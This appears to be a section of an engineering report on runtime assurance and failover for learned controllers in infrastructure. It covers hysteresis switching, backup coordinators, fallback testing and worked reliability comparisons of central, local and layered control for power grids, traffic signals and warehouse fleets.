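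A monitor can keep a learned controller and its fallback from rapidly trading control by using a different threshold for each direction. Suppose the learned controller raises the load on a power line by 1 percentage point a minute and the fallback lowers it at the same rate. If the monitor switches in both directions at 90 percent, control may change hands every minute. If it switches to the fallback at 95 percent and back at 85, each controller runs for ten minutes at a time. The gap between the thresholds is called hysteresis, and *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that it guarantees a minimum time between switches. If the gap is $w$ and the measured quantity changes no faster than $r$, that time is at least $w/r$.

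*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) applies the idea to a design with several fallbacks and requires a stricter condition for returning to the main controller than for leaving it. Only the return should be delayed, because a minimum time before the move to the fallback could keep a dangerous controller in charge. Many sites returning at once can also cause a surge, so their returns should be staggered.

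A backup coordinator normally starts when it stops hearing from the main one. If only the link between them has failed, both may run at once. Some cabinets might then follow one coordinator's plan and some the other's, or a single cabinet might receive conflicting settings.

One way to keep two coordinators from acting at once is to make the main coordinator renew its permission to send settings every 30 seconds. The backup waits 40 seconds before taking over, to allow for differences between their clocks. This leaves about 10 seconds without a coordinator, which does no harm if the local layer is safe on its own. Another way is to run three coordinators and let one act only while it can reach at least one of the others. If a broken link splits them, at most one side has two coordinators and can continue. With either method, each new coordinator should also attach a higher number to its commands,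 so that the cabinets can reject late commands from the old one. These rules handle crashes and broken links but offer little protection against a captured coordinator, which can ignore them.

An untested fallback can break years before anyone needs it. If hidden faults appear at random, once every five years on average, a town that first needs its fallback after five years has a 63 percent chance of finding it broken. Testing monthly and repairing any fault found keeps that chance to about 2 percent at most. Tests can themselves be dangerous, as the Chernobyl disaster showed when it occurred during a safety test, so testing should start with one site at a quiet hour, with the ordinary controller ready to resume.

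The test should include the switch to the fallback controller. If a learned controller has set a generator to 80 megawatts and the fallback starts from 50, the switch cuts output by 30 megawatts. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes backup controllers that continuously compute a safe response so that one is always ready. If the fallback also tracks the generator's actual output, it can take over without a jump.

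### Working a choice

Suppose a central controller for the town provides 100 units of service when it works, which is 99.9 percent of the time, and none when it is down. Twenty local controllers together provide 92 units when all of them work, and each works 99 percent of the time. Average service is 100 × 0.999 = 99.9 units for the central controller and 92 × 0.99 ≈ 91.1 units for the local controllers.

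The centre wins on this measure, but it fails all at once. Let a total outage count $w$ times its size. The centre then scores $100-0.1w$. Twenty independent local controllers practically never fail together, so their score stays at 91.1. The two are equal when

$$w=\frac{100-91.08}{0.1}\approx 89$$

For decentralized control to do better, an hour without any service would have to do 89 times as much harm as the same loss spread among single junctions. If harm grows with the square of the number of junctions lost, as in an earlier example, it does only 400/20 = 20 times as much, and centralized control still does better.

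If a timer in each cabinet holds service at 60 while the centre is down, an outage reduces service by 40 instead of 100, and the break-even weight rises to 8.92/0.04 = 223. Other assumptions raise or lower the weight substantially.

| Change to the original example | Weight above which the local design wins |
|---|---|
| None | 89 |
| A timer holds service at 60 during central outages | 223 |
| The centre works 99% of the time | 9 |
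| The centre works 99.99% of the time | 892 |
| Local controllers deliver 98 instead of 92 | 30 |
| A tenth of local downtime comes from a fault that hits all twenty | about 1,100 |
| The same shared fault, and a timer for the centre only | The local design never wins |

The shared fault changes the result most. It stops all twenty local controllers 0.1 percent of the time, as often as the centre fails, so the local design loses nearly all of its advantage in total outages and still provides lower everyday service. If the shared fault lasted more than about nine and a half hours a year, central control would be better at any weight, even without a timer. The robustness of local control therefore depends mostly on the controllers failing independently, and a buyer who chooses it for that reason should check that they do.

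The weight depends on how long the system takes to recover after the controller comes back. If a five-minute controller crash brought down a grid that then took 16 hours to restore, as parts of Spain's did in 2025, the loss would be 192 times the loss from the crash alone, which is above the break-even weight of 89. Traffic signals that fall back to a timer recover much faster, so their weight is probably far lower.

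Suppose a layered design has a coordinator that works 99.9 percent of the time and raises service to 100, and local controllers that deliver 92 without it. Average service is 0.99 × (99.9 + 0.09) = 99.0, where the 0.99 accounts for equipment failures at the junctions. The layered design beats the purely local one however heavily total outages are weighted. It beats the centralized design once the service lost in a total outage is weighted more than 10 times, or more than 25 times if the centralized design has a timer. The comparison is slightly unfair to the layered design, because it doesn't count these equipment failures against the centralized one.

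False handovers for 6 percent of the time would lower the layered design's score by only another half a point, since each one drops service from 100 to 92. A switching fault that stopped service to the whole town would matter much more. At a weight of 89, about eight hours of such stoppages a year would erase the layered design's lead over local control alone. The tests of handover, return and duplicate coordinators should therefore be part of the approval, before installation.

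### Matching the design to the system

The buyer can use Perrow's list of traits to judge coupling by asking whether the process can wait, whether its steps can change order, whether another method would reach the same goal, and how much spare capacity there is. If all four answers are "no" or "very little", local controllers must act at once, and their combined response must be checked across the whole system in advance. Many shared connections, feedback loops and indirect readings are a reason to keep experienced people near the equipment and to leave wide margins.

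The table applies these questions to the three kinds of infrastructure. The divisions of tasks are starting points based on simulations, a few real outages and existing practice, because no field trial has compared complete designs.

| | Power grid | Traffic signals | Warehouse or delivery fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of response needed | Milliseconds to seconds for voltage and frequency, minutes for balancing areas | Seconds at a junction, minutes along a main road | Under a second to avoid a collision, seconds to minutes for routes |
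| Strength of coupling | Strong, since a disturbance can cross a country in seconds | Moderate, since a queue takes minutes to reach the next junction | Strong in crowded aisles, weak between delivery vans |
| Safe stopped state | None for the whole grid. One unit can disconnect if others don't do so at the same reading | A timer, or failing that an all-way stop | Robots stop in place, unless they block an aisle or an exit. Vans park off the traffic lane |
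| Suggested division of tasks | Local controllers hold voltage and frequency. A coordinator sets targets and reserves within fixed limits | Cabinets switch the lights and enforce the longest red. A coordinator adjusts timings | Robots and vans brake and avoid obstacles alone. Zone coordinators manage aisles, and a fleet manager assigns work |
| Tests to pass before approval | Cut the coordinator's link, then fail a large generator. Sweep voltage and frequency with all devices responding together. Falsify readings within the normal range | Cut the office link through a full rush hour. Apply the worst permitted settings at every junction. Disable more and more detectors until service collapses | Crash the fleet manager with the aisles full, then measure how long the backlog takes to clear. Trigger help requests from every vehicle at once |
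| Tests of the switching, for all three | Force handovers and returns near the threshold, under load | Run two coordinators with the link between them cut | Start the fallback on real equipment, one zone at a time |
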